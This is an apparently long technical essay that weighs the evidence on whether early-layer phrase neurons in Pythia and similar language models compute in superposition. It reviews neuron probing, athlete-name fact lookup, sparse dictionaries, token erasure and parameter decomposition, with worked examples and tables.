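Even if Pythia's phrase neurons compute conjunctions and each responds to many phrases, the layer computes in superposition only if it detects more phrases than it has neurons. Looking at one neuron can't settle this because superposition depends on how many features the whole layer represents, which is why Gurnee and colleagues call superposition a global property and polysemanticity a local one.

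"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" probed for 21 phrases, far fewer than the 8,192 neurons in a layer of Pythia 1B. Even if every phrase had five strong neurons of its own, those neurons would make up only about 1.3% of the layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski later tested 1,500 phrases, but each layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons. Phrases could most easily outnumber neurons in Pythia 70M, the model that contains N111, where 2,049 phrases in one layer would be enough.

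### The argument from rare phrases and names

Gurnee and colleagues argue indirectly that phrases outnumber neurons. Internet text contains a very long tail of meaningful n-grams, and a model could predict text better by memorising them. Models also respond sensibly to a wide range of compound words and facts, apparently far more than they have neurons. The main example is people's names. GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons, and they think it probably has information about more people than that. They also think that sums of token embeddings couldn't hold all this information, so some nonlinear step must recognise each name and add the right information.

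If GPT-3 had a separate detector for each of more than 5 million people, at least one of its layers would have to compute more features than it has neurons. But Gurnee and colleagues don't estimate how many people GPT-3 has information about, and the Pythia models are much smaller. Pythia 70M, which has 12,288 neurons in total, probably has information about far fewer people than GPT-3 does, so we would need a separate estimate for it.

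The argument also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model needs a detector for every phrase it handles well. An attention head can copy "social" to the position of "security", and each token can then separately make "benefits" more likely to come next. Gurnee and colleagues mention that even models with one attention layer and no MLP can learn skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current one together predict a third. The long tail shows that a model has plenty of phrases to learn, which makes superposition plausible, but it doesn't show how many of them a layer of Pythia detects.

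### Counting phrases from the neurons they share

One could estimate the number without listing every phrase. Let n be the number of neurons in a layer, q the average number of phrases that activate a neuron, and r the average number of neurons that a phrase activates. Counting every pair of a neuron and a phrase that activates it gives nq pairs. Each phrase appears in r of them on average, so

number of phrases = nq / r.

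A layer detects more phrases than it has neurons only if, on average, the number of phrases each neuron responds to is greater than the number of neurons each phrase activates. Take a layer of 2,048 neurons, each of which responds to 50 phrases. If each phrase activates three neurons, the layer detects about 34,000 phrases. If each phrase activates 50 neurons, it detects only 2,048. The neurons are equally polysemantic in both cases, so polysemanticity alone doesn't show that phrases outnumber neurons.

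The Pythia study gives only a rough idea of q and r. Gurnee and colleagues showed that N111 and the seven neurons numbered 0 have many unrelated triggers, but they didn't estimate how many, which would give q. One to five neurons stand out for a phrase, which suggests that r is small, but the rest of the top 50 also detect the phrase well, so r could be anywhere from one to more than 50.

A neuron's long list of triggers includes phrases that activate it only weakly, while the small number of neurons per phrase counts only strong responses, so the two should not be combined to estimate the number of phrases. Suppose each phrase activates three neurons strongly and 50 at least weakly, and each neuron responds strongly to 12 phrases and at least weakly to 200. The table shows the estimates for a layer of 2,048 neurons.

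| Responses counted | q | r | Estimated number of phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong only | 12 | 3 | 8,192 |
| Strong and weak | 200 | 50 | 8,192 |
| All triggers, but only strong neurons | 200 | 3 | 136,533 |

The first two rows agree because each uses one standard throughout. The third overestimates the number almost seventeenfold.

The average q must also include neurons that detect no phrases, which a search for phrase neurons would miss. A better estimate would come from counting the phrases that activate each neuron in a random sample, then counting the neurons activated by each phrase in a random sample of those phrases, with the same activation threshold for both counts. Even then, nq / r would only estimate how many phrases activate neurons, not whether those phrases can be distinguished using the neurons' activations.

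### How many neurons a phrase uses

Gurnee and colleagues give a reason to think a model uses more neurons for a phrase than a probe needs. A probe only has to put the phrase on the right side of a threshold, but a later layer that uses the result also benefits from a wide gap between the phrase and everything else, because a narrow gap lets through more noise. More neurons can widen the gap even when the probe already makes no mistakes.

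The F1 score doesn't show this, because it counts only right and wrong answers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also measured the logistic loss, which keeps falling as the scores of correctly classified examples move further from the threshold. Correctly classified examples that score 1 and 3 above the threshold count equally towards F1, but their losses are 0.31 and 0.05.

The loss followed a power law, falling by about the same proportion with each doubling of k, until more neurons stopped helping. If this kink in the curve marks the number of neurons the model uses for the phrase, it is an estimate of r.

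But the loss followed the same pattern when they replaced the neurons with random mixtures of neurons. A random mixture combines all the neurons in the layer, so the position of a kink among mixtures can't be the number of neurons the model uses. The kink may partly reflect the probe's training data. Each phrase has at most 10,000 sequences, some of which contain clues to the topic, and once a probe has learned everything it can from them, its loss will stop falling whatever the model does.

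### What the random mixtures show

Gurnee and colleagues used random mixtures mainly to check that individual neurons are meaningful units. If the neurons were polysemantic only because of an arbitrary rotation of the feature directions, a typical neuron would detect phrases no better than a random mixture.

In layers 1 to 4 of Pythia 1B, however, the 50 best neurons for a phrase scored higher than the 50 best mixtures. Gurnee and colleagues think the test may understate the difference, because telling a phrase from its near misses is easy and clues in the surrounding text could help the mixtures.

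This is good evidence against a rotation, but we need another premise to conclude that the phrases outnumber the neurons. Each neuron applies its own GELU, so two features that share a neuron can interfere with each other. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect a model with enough neurons to give each feature its own. On that view, if neurons are meaningful units and still respond to many phrases, there must be more phrases than neurons.

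Even if neurons are the right units, sharing them does not prove that the network has too few. Newgas's network shared neurons between pairs even when it had a neuron for every pair. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues showing that polysemantic neurons can arise in networks that have enough neurons. Training may produce shared neurons because of the weights' starting values or because it penalises large weights.

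### Large weights and negative biases

The other evidence comes from the weights. For every neuron in all seven models, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the length of its input weight vector by its bias. The early layers stood out for combining large weights with strongly negative biases. The researchers took this as a sign of superposition and suggested that the first quarter of the MLP layers use much more superposition than the rest.

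The prediction comes from a construction that stores n features in a plane. Only one feature is on at a time, as with bigrams that end at the same token. The features are arrows of length α, spaced evenly around a circle. To read a feature, a ReLU neuron projects the stored vector onto that feature's arrow and adds a bias b. When one feature is on, the reading for a feature k places around the circle is

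ReLU(α² · cos(2πk/n) + b).

The feature that is on has k = 0 and should read 1, so α² + b = 1. Its two neighbours should read 0, so α² · cos(2π/n) + b = 0. Solving the two equations gives

α² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and b = 1 − α².

With five features, α² is 1.447 and b is −0.447. The active feature's output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. Its two neighbours get 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the other two get −1.618, which the ReLU turns into 0. With 20 features, the arrows are much closer together, so the weights and bias must be much larger in magnitude to separate them.

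| | 5 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between neighbours | 72° | 18° |
| Arrow length α | 1.20 | 4.52 |
| Bias b | −0.447 | −19.4 |
| α × b | −0.538 | −87.8 |

Gurnee and colleagues give the product of length and bias as cos(2π/n) / (cos(2π/n) − 1), where n is the number of features. This formula gives −0.447 for n = 5 and −19.4 for n = 20, which are the values of the bias alone, so it seems to be missing a factor of α, the length. Their conclusion still holds, because the corrected product also becomes more negative as n grows. But the bias is negative only with five or more features. It is 0 with four and positive with three, although both cases already put more than two features into a plane.

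In principle, the plane can hold any number of features, but the readings become more sensitive to error as features are added. With 20 features, a reading of 1 is the difference between 20.4 and 19.4, so a stored vector that was 5% too short would reduce the reading to 0. With five features, the same error would reduce it only to 0.93. A count of the phrases that a layer can distinguish therefore means little without a stated margin for error.

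A more serious difficulty is that the construction has one ReLU neuron for every feature, so the features are crowded in the plane but do not share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues say that it models superposition in the residual stream, not among neurons. They expect networks with fewer neurons than features to remove interference in a similar way, and they think the two kinds of superposition may occur together. They call the weights suggestive evidence and accept that something else could explain the pattern.

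An ordinary AND gate is one alternative explanation for the weights. The "social security" gate has two weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so the product of its weight vector's length and its bias is −1.4. Tripling the weights and bias, which makes a GELU neuron behave more like a ReLU gate, changes the product to −12.7. For a neuron in the six-neuron athlete network, with eight weights of 1 and a bias of −1, the product is −2.8. Sharpening a dedicated gate therefore has a larger effect in this comparison than sharing a neuron among four names. The weights fit the view that early neurons apply a threshold to their inputs, as a conjunction requires, but they are weak evidence about how many phrases share each neuron.

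### Composition instead of superposition

A layer can distinguish many phrases with few neurons by representing properties the phrases share. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, calls this strategy composition and distinguishes it from superposition, using codes for coloured shapes that Thorpe devised in 1989. For four colours and four shapes, which make 16 combinations, the codes compare as follows.

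| Code | What a neuron responds to | Neurons needed |
|---|---|---|
| Local | One combination, such as a green square | 16 |
| Compositional | One colour or one shape | 8 |
| Dense | Several unrelated combinations | 4 |

The compositional code has only eight features (four colours and four shapes), so it involves no superposition. The dense code treats the 16 combinations of colour and shape as separate features and identifies each by its pattern across four neurons. Olah regards this as the extreme case of superposition.

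The two strategies compete for the same patterns of activity. Eleven on-off neurons have 2,048 possible patterns. If any set of features can be on at once, each set needs its own pattern, so the neurons can represent only 11 features. If only one feature is ever on, as with phrases of the same length, they can represent up to 2,048, though reading the features back takes a nonlinear step.

Composition can make a count of successful probes misleading. In the compositional code, a probe can detect any of the 16 combinations by adding a colour neuron to a shape neuron, so counting successful probes would give 16 features on eight neurons. Likewise, a large number of detectable phrases would show superposition in Pythia only if the readouts were accurate enough to rule out sums of separate tokens.

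Gurnee and colleagues point out that a union of narrower features is sometimes easy to recognize. They found separate neurons for different sports, and a probe for athletes in general could succeed by adding them up. Only one of those neurons activates for each athlete, which shows that the probe's feature is a union. The three "social security" neurons all activate for the same phrase, so they are not a union of this kind. But they could still detect separate features that are all present at once, as green and square are in a green square.

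There is good evidence that language models reuse neurons in this way. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) looked for groups of neurons that are active together. The groups for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. These groups had little overlap with those for randomly chosen features.

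Amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. A day's logit is the score that the model converts into that day's probability. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's logit and lowered most of the others. A core neuron responds to seven different words, but all seven are days, so we don't need a shortage of neurons to explain why they share one.

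N111 is harder to explain this way. "Prime factors", "International Coven" and the beginning of "Schönheit" have no obvious property in common, though someone could always propose an obscure one. A fairer test would check whether phrases that share a neuron are more alike in meaning than randomly chosen phrases. Shafran and colleagues can't settle whether the phrases outnumber the neurons either, because they tested fewer than 500 features at a time, and a layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons.

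### Phrases that share a word

A neuron that responds to one word can also look polysemantic if the word has several unrelated meanings. For example, a neuron that is active for "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers responds to two things if we count meanings, but it may only detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa measured how much this affects standard evidence for superposition, using 407 words with more than one meaning and nine models, including three from the Pythia family.

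They compared the neuron activations for pairs of sentences. In some pairs the target word was the same but had different meanings, and in others two different words had the same meaning. Two more conditions, with both the same and both different, gave the full range of overlap. They then calculated

lexical ratio = (same word, different meaning − different word, same meaning) / (both same − both different).

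Each term in the formula is an average overlap. If the four terms are, in order, 0.6, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. A positive ratio means sharing a word produces more overlap than sharing a meaning. The ratio was positive in all nine models and highest in the early layers, where the phrase neurons are. In GPT-2 it fell from 0.74 in layer 0 to 0.63 in layer 1 and 0.29 in the last layer.

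Pythia 1B had a ratio of 0.84 in layer 0, but this is almost inevitable because an MLP that receives only the current token can't distinguish between the meanings of "bank".

The effect on the overall count of polysemantic neurons is smaller than these ratios suggest. In about 57% of the input pairs that activated an apparently polysemantic neuron, the two inputs shared a word, but that figure covers only words with several meanings. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard score for the effect in GPT-2, they reclassified 6.5% to 10.4% of the neurons it had flagged. They don't deny that genuine superposition exists.

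Counting phrases that share a word as separate triggers could inflate q. A neuron that responds to "factors" after "prime", "risk" and "growth" might be detecting "factors" and responding more strongly after a few particular words, but a list of its triggers would count three phrases. Shared words can't account for N111, whose known triggers end in different tokens, and the compound-word test penalises a neuron that responds to every "security". If a neuron's 50 triggers ended in only 10 different tokens, counting each token once would reduce q from 50 to 10. With r = 3, the estimate for a layer of 2,048 neurons would fall from about 34,000 triggers to about 6,800. That is still more triggers than neurons, but a correction of this size could change the answer if r were larger.

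### Dictionaries and sparse circuits

Another way to count features is to learn them from the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers have found dictionaries with many more features than the layer has neurons, and many of the features are easy to interpret. But the researchers choose the dictionary's size, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that dictionary methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

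Shi and colleagues explain that an autoencoder can also split one of the model's features into several. They cite a study by Korznikov and colleagues in which autoencoders whose feature directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several evaluations. The number of features in an autoencoder's dictionary is therefore poor evidence of how many the model computes.

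Recent work also challenges the assumption that dictionaries describe a model's computation more compactly than its neurons do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons with autoencoder features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents". For each kind of unit, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of units that accounts for the model's choice.

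Researchers tested a circuit by fixing every unit outside it at its average value and checking whether the model still preferred the correct verb. They then fixed only the circuit's units and checked whether the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly, and circuits of autoencoder features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons together. Circuits built from the neurons themselves were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from that output.

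The result suggests that r can be fairly small, at least for this task, because we wouldn't expect 200 neurons to be enough if every feature were spread over thousands. But a small r makes superposition more likely for any given q, because the number of phrases is nq / r. The experiment doesn't measure q. All the test sentences follow a few grammatical templates, so the same 200 neurons could each respond to hundreds of phrases that never appear in those sentences.

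## Whether later layers use the detected phrases

A phrase detector helps a model predict text only if later layers use its output. Gurnee and colleagues did not test this for the compound-word neurons. The closest causal study is *Fact Finding*, a series of posts from December 2023 in which Google DeepMind investigated how Pythia 2.8B recalls an athlete's sport from the athlete's name. A name like "Michael Jordan" resembles a compound word because its two tokens identify the person only when combined. The researchers chose names partly because they expected early MLP layers to recognise them using superposition.

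### How the model finds an athlete's sport

Each prompt gave a fact about the golfer Tiger Woods as an example, followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The study covered 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players. The researchers started with several thousand athletes and kept those for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They warn that the model was probably just guessing correctly for some of them.

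To trace the answer back through the model, they replaced one component's output along a single path with its output from a run on an athlete in a different sport. If the answer shifts towards the other sport, that path carries information about the sport. The answer came largely from a few attention heads in the second half of the model, which mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important one, head 20 in layer 16, got most of its information from earlier MLPs at that token.

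For athletes' names, later layers use what the MLPs compute, at least at the scale of whole layers. Google DeepMind adds that the computation would be worth studying even if the model's answer came mainly from some parallel mechanism, because mapping separate tokens to a readable sport probably involves superposition anyway. This is close to the looser view of the fourth condition, which requires only that a readout exists.

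The researchers then removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the lookup intact. The table shows how often a linear classifier, built from the weights of head 20, still identified the correct sport.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything up to layer 16 | 98% |
| Everything up to layer 6 | about 90% |
| The same, without the text before the name or the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
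| The same, with the layer 1 MLP fixed at its average output | 81% |

For names of exactly two tokens, the model can be simplified further to the reduced model already mentioned, in which only the MLPs of layers 2 to 6 process the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Its accuracy of 86% isn't directly comparable with the 81% in the table, because it covers only a filtered set of names.

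Removing the text before the name reduced accuracy only slightly, so the model looks up an athlete's sport even without earlier text prompting it to. Removing the attention outputs of layer 0 or layer 1 severely reduced accuracy, as we would expect if those layers bring the first name to the surname's position.

A linear readout of the sum of the two vectors would not identify the sport reliably, because it would make the same errors on crossed pairs as an additive neuron does. Avoiding these errors requires something like an AND of the two names, which only the five MLPs can compute in the reduced model.

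### Neurons that recognise a name in one step

The simplest way for the MLPs to do the lookup would be with neurons like the shared AND gates in the six-neuron athlete network. Google DeepMind calls this hypothesis single-step detokenization. Under this hypothesis, each neuron computes an AND on the raw name tokens for a set of athletes, and its output adds everything the model can recall about those athletes to the residual stream. The neurons' sets of athletes overlap, because one neuron per athlete would involve no superposition.

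The researchers did not expect a real model to match the strict version exactly, but that version makes testable predictions. If it is right, none of the five MLPs depends on another's output. A neuron that recognises Michael Jordan should matter equally for every fact about him. The neurons that supply the sport to later heads should compute the AND with their own GELUs.

To test whether later MLPs depend on earlier ones, the researchers replaced each earlier MLP's contribution to the later MLPs' inputs with its average over athletes. They left unchanged its contribution to the attention heads that read the sport. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they replaced the layer 2 MLP's contribution, so the later MLPs use something that the layer 2 MLP produces.

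That product need not be an AND. The layer 2 MLP might, for example, double the surname's vector for every athlete, and the later MLPs might have adapted to the doubled vector. Replacing the layer's output with an average would then make them perform worse even though the layer had detected no names. Google DeepMind therefore counts this result only against the simplest form of the hypothesis.

### Nine facts about Michael Jordan

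To test whether neurons serve every fact about a person, the researchers used nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall: his sport, league, team, shirt number, the state where he went to college, the year the NBA drafted him, a year he played at the Olympics, the team he owned and the film he starred in. They fixed each neuron in the five MLPs at its average value, one at a time, and recorded how much the probability of each correct answer changed.

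If the same neurons recognise Michael Jordan for every purpose, a neuron that matters for his sport should also matter for his college. But the correlation across neurons between how much they mattered for one fact and for another was very low for every pair of facts except his draft year and Olympics year. That pair had a moderate correlation, possibly just because both answers are years.

So there seems to be no set of "Michael Jordan" neurons that all the facts depend on equally. This is a problem for the idea that the model first identifies a name with a few neurons and then reads everything from them. A correlation over roughly 50,000 neurons could miss a small shared group, but the researchers also saw no relation in the scatter plots. Other parts of the model might also compensate when one neuron is missing, which would distort the measured effects.

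The result is still consistent with neurons that each recognise the name but add only some of the facts about him. It also covers only one athlete, because the researchers had difficulty collecting other facts for many athletes.

### Where the conjunction comes from

The remaining test used the interaction score, which measures how much a neuron's response to both tokens together exceeds the sum of its responses to each alone. The researchers looked at neurons that directly affect what head 20 reads, and compared each neuron's score after the GELU with the part the GELU added.

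The table shows two invented neurons, with a ReLU in place of the GELU to keep the numbers simple. Neuron A receives an additive input. Neuron B receives the same input plus 3 for the full name, which an earlier layer has detected.

| Input | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Michael Jordan" | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| "Michael" with another surname | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Jordan" with another first name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
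| Neither name | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **Interaction score** | **0** | **1** | **3** | **4** |

Neuron A's nonlinearity produces all of its interaction score. Neuron B's nonlinearity raises its score from 3 to 4, so it produces only a quarter of the total. If detokenization happens in a single step, the neurons that supply the sport should resemble neuron A. In Pythia 2.8B, the nonlinearity's median share of the score was about 23%, so most of these neurons look more like neuron B.

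This was the most elaborate experiment, and Google DeepMind advises against relying on it too heavily. It involved many subjective choices about which neurons to include and how to combine the results, although the finding seemed robust to them. Some of the neurons may also only amplify a sport that earlier layers have already identified, and these would fail the test regardless of what the other neurons did.

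The test counts against a direct route from a single AND to the answer, but it leaves open whether earlier neurons compute ANDs in superposition. If most of the conjunction is computed before it reaches these neurons, earlier MLP neurons must have computed it, because the reduced model has nothing else that could. The phrase-detecting neurons in early layers could perform this kind of intermediate step.

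### Hash and lookup

Google DeepMind considered another hypothesis, which it calls hash and lookup. Under this hypothesis, the early MLPs scramble each pair of names into a vector nearly at right angles to the vector for every other pair, and later MLPs map these vectors to facts. The scrambling step is a hash function, meaning its output looks random but is always the same for the same input.

Suppose the hash gives "Michael Jordan", "Tim Duncan", "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" four perpendicular directions. A neuron whose weights are the sum of the directions for the two basketball players, Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, receives an input of 1 for either player's name and 0 for the other two names. It can therefore recognise the players without the errors that an additive input would cause.

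Hashing requires no information about which names are real, and even an MLP with random weights should do it fairly well. All the memorised facts would be in the lookup step. Similarly, a layer could compute ANDs indiscriminately, and later weights could select the useful ones. If Pythia processed compound words this way, an early layer would respond to "living factors" about as distinctively as to "prime factors", and only later layers would distinguish phrases from random pairs.

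The strict version of the hypothesis, that the early MLPs only hash, fails. A linear probe for the sport became more accurate fairly smoothly from layer to layer. If the early MLPs only hashed, its accuracy should have stayed at chance until the lookup layers and then improved abruptly. The early MLPs also produce larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, a difference that a pure hash would not produce.

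Other results fit a weaker version of the hashing hypothesis, in which the early layers mostly hash but also retrieve some information about the sport. The MLPs make the combined representation of the two names much less additive, as hashing should. Probe accuracy also rose significantly between layers 4 and 5, which suggests layer 5 is partly specialised for lookup.

One experiment at first seemed to support the hypothesis more directly. If the model looks up each athlete separately, each athlete's vector should contain unique information that matters for the answer. The researchers removed from each vector the part that lay in the span of the other athletes' vectors, which covered about 1,500 of the 2,560 dimensions. A neuron that detects baseball players could still distinguish them using what remained, with an AUC of about 60% (guessing gives 50%).

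But the researchers later realised that the remainder could still contain shared information. If every baseball player's vector is a common "plays baseball" direction plus a lot of noise, the span of 1,500 noisy vectors may not fully include the common direction. Part of that direction then remains after the removal, and the neuron may be responding to it. They concluded that the partial version of hash and lookup is very hard to falsify.

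### The baseball neuron

The neuron in that experiment is L5N6045 (neuron 6045 in layer 5). It is one of the few single neurons the researchers could interpret, and its output distinguishes baseball players from the other athletes with an AUC of 89.3%.

The neuron also affects the model's answers. Head 20 reads its output and raises the score for baseball while lowering the score for football. Fixing the neuron at its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Assuming the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct answer fell from about 85% to 75%. Fixing the neuron at 0 raised the loss to 0.559, or a typical probability of about 57%, but this also removes the constant amount that the neuron contributes for all athletes. Fixing it at its average is therefore a better way to measure the information it passes to later layers.

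The neuron partly amplifies existing evidence that an athlete plays baseball, because its input weights overlap with the direction it writes and with the directions that head 20 reads as baseball. When the researchers removed these directions from its input weights, its AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so most of its ability to recognise baseball players comes from other information.

On ordinary text the neuron also seems to respond to unrelated things, such as "External" in "External Links" and "goal" in "football goalkeeping", so it is probably polysemantic, like the phrase neurons. But its response to hundreds of different names is not itself a sign of superposition, because the names share an obvious property, unlike N111's known triggers.

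### Why the computation resisted explanation

One of the researchers wrote that they had "mostly failed at the ambitious version of this goal", which was to reverse-engineer how the five MLPs perform the lookup. They had shown that the MLPs compose with each other and found a few interpretable neurons, but couldn't describe the algorithm.

Their explanation is that the task is mostly memorisation. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help a model work out that George Brett plays baseball, so there are few general rules to learn. When a model follows a rule, researchers can look for the intermediate quantities used to compute it, but a table of arbitrary facts has none. Many different settings of the weights could store the table equally well, and training doesn't particularly favour one that people can interpret.

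This explanation may apply to phrase detection too, because nothing general about "social" and "security" explains why they form a phrase while "social" and "factors" do not. If so, researchers might well be able to list a neuron's triggers without finding any order in them. However, failing to explain a computation is poor evidence that it uses superposition. The study covered 1,500 athletes and about 50,000 neurons, which is enough for each athlete to have 30 separate neurons.

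Compact lookups are at least possible, and a transformer can learn to use them. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues hand-constructed MLPs that map F keys to F values. The MLP compresses each key into a code of roughly log F numbers and then expands the code into the stored value. The number of parameters needed is proportional to F log F, which matches the theoretical minimum.

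A one-layer transformer containing such an MLP recalled over 99% of the facts in a synthetic task. When Dugan and colleagues replaced a trained MLP with one that stored different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without retraining. This required changes to the architecture, such as removing the residual connections so that information couldn't bypass the MLP. They also found that spreading out the stored values let an MLP hold more facts but made it harder for the transformer to use. Training may therefore not favour the most compact code. Each key in this construction is already a single vector, so the construction shows how a lookup step could work, but not how the model recognises two tokens as a pair.

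### From athletes' names to compound words

In the early stages of the athlete circuit, attention brings the two tokens of a name together and MLPs combine them. Models probably handle compound words the same way. Several layers can share this work for names, so a search for phrase detectors in a single layer could find neurons that do only part of the detection.

But N111 is in layer 1, and the three tests of single-step detokenization covered only layers 2 to 6. The reduced model leaves out the layer 1 MLP because fixing its output at the average lowered accuracy only from 85% to 81%. Google DeepMind found signs that this MLP also helps later attention heads tell whether a name belongs to an athlete at all, and so whether there is a sport to retrieve. Layer 1 may thus recognise something about names that later layers use.

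The model also needs to combine the words in names more than those in compound words. "Michael" and "Jordan" are each weak evidence of basketball, so a model that cannot combine them will often be wrong. It has less need to combine "social" and "security" because each can make "benefits" more likely on its own. However, common phrases appear so often in the training data that even a small improvement in predicting what follows them would be worthwhile.

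The outputs also differ. The athlete task has only three possible answers, so the model can get the sport right by grouping hundreds of names together, without representing each name separately. Correct answers therefore don't show that the names can be told apart, which computing them in superposition would require.

The substitution method could directly test whether later layers use detected compound words. One could run Pythia on a passage ending in "social security", give the three "social security" neurons the activations they have for "airport security", and measure how far the probability of "benefits" falls. Doing the same with three equally active neurons that don't respond to the phrase would provide a baseline. If the probability falls further when the phrase neurons are changed, restricting the substitution to one path at a time would show which later layers use their output.

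A small effect would be hard to interpret, because other neurons also respond to the phrase and later attention heads can copy "social" to the same position again. To address this, one could substitute the activations of progressively more neurons, starting with the best detectors, and check how quickly the effect grows.

### Words that act as single units

Studies of split words provide evidence that models use combined representations outside the athlete task. *From Tokens to Words* reports ablations of Llama 2-7B in which the model needed its MLP outputs to recognise a word. The researchers split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then compared each MLP's output at the last piece with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. If the closest match was "eating", they took that MLP to be writing the whole word into the residual stream.

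Only about 5% of layers did this for a given word. The researchers could recover the whole word from the residual stream in 85% of cases without ablation, but in 18% after removing the outputs that carried it. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect. The comparison is partly circular, because they used the same kind of match to choose which outputs to remove and to measure the effect.

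Their test with capital cities avoids this problem because it measures what the model predicts next. They split country names into two pieces and asked the model for the capitals.

| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name intact | 95% |
| Name split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random MLP outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with the MLP outputs that carry the country's name removed | 41% |

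The drop to 41% is good evidence that later layers use the whole-word representation. But each ablation removes an MLP layer's entire output at that token, so the test can't show whether a few neurons wrote the country's name or whether those neurons also help represent other words. Each country's name also has its own token, so the model has seen it as a single unit in training.

For words that always take several tokens, *From Tokens to Words* instead took the vector at a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt for repeating a word. Llama 2-7B then produced the full word in up to 64% of cases, with the best results for vectors from layers 5 to 7. The model can read one vector as a complete word, even though it never received such a vector as an input in training. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector worked. The model may have no single representation of those words, or this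 method may fail to detect it.

Neither experiment included phrases made of whole words. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues studied multi-token names and words and found some signs of a similar process for phrases. They trained linear probes on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current and preceding tokens after the early layers, but their accuracy dropped sharply at the last token of names such as "Star Wars" and of words that take several tokens.

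Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a by-product of the model replacing separate tokens with a representation of the whole. To look for other units, they gave each sequence of tokens a score based on how much the probes' probabilities for the correct tokens fell between layers 1 and 9. For "social security", the score would be

(drop for "security" at "security" + drop for "social" at "security" − three drops for tokens before the phrase) / 5.

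The score subtracts the drops for the two tokens before "social", read at "social", and the drop for the token just before the phrase, read at "security". These terms lower the score if the model also loses information about tokens outside the phrase. That would suggest that the real unit is longer or that the loss is unrelated to the phrase.

The highest-scoring sequences for Llama-2-7b include "lower case" and "processing elements", and those for Llama-3-8b include "gold medalists". So some phrases made of whole words leave the same trace as multi-token names. But the method recovered less than 2% of the multi-token words in the test text, and Feucht and colleagues have no independent list of the units a model uses, so a high score may be an error of the method.

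Erasure also doesn't show that later layers use a new representation. A linear probe can fail even when the information remains, because the model may now encode the token in a different direction. If information about the separate tokens does fade, that would be evidence against subtractive neurons in these models, because later layers would need that information to tell which phrase is present.

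### Looking for phrases in the weights

All of these methods start from activations. Parameter decomposition instead breaks a model's weight matrices into simple pieces and looks for the few that matter on each input. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters that they trained on part of the Pile. Each piece reads one direction from its input and writes one direction to its output. The model used about 10,000 pieces overall and needed about 205 of them at any one token.

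One of their examples is a two-token detector that doesn't depend on an MLP neuron. In layer 1's attention, one component responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems" at the current position, and another responds to the word "it" at earlier positions. The strength of attention between the two positions depends on the product of the two responses. A product of two values that are each 0 or 1 is 1 only when both are 1, so the attention layer itself computes an AND of "it" and the verb.

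In the same example, the model often detects a verb without using that information. The piece for verbs is strongly active on most verbs of this type, but the model usually needs it only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. After "she" or "they", ablating it generally doesn't change the output. A probe on this piece would find the verb in both cases. The detector is also rather crude, since it can connect a verb with an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

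If attention heads can compute conjunctions, the MLP neurons in the next layer may receive some phrases already detected. But attention seems unlikely to handle most compound words this way, at least in this model. Layer 1's attention has only 15 active pieces that respond to the current token in this role and 48 that respond to earlier tokens, which allow at most 720 combinations. Many of these have general roles, such as attending to the preceding token.

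Layer 1's MLP has fewer active pieces than one might expect from a layer full of phrase detectors. The layer has 848 active pieces, of which 386 are in its attention matrices, leaving about 460 for an MLP with 3,072 neurons. The method allows more pieces than neurons, so it could in principle have found more phrases than neurons if each phrase had its own piece. However, one piece could help detect many phrases, for example by passing information about the preceding token to all the neurons that use it.

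The decomposition may also have missed rare phrases. When Braun and colleagues kept only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. A model probably learns many rare phrases later than that, and their detectors could be part of what the decomposition fails to reproduce.

Braun and colleagues also traced how pieces influence each other on particular prompts. To explain why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost", they found six pieces that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 when all the others were switched off, higher than the full model's 0.586. When they searched for the most damaging way to switch the others partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005, which suggests that the six pieces are not a complete circuit. A circuit of 150 pieces held up much better,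 at 0.443.

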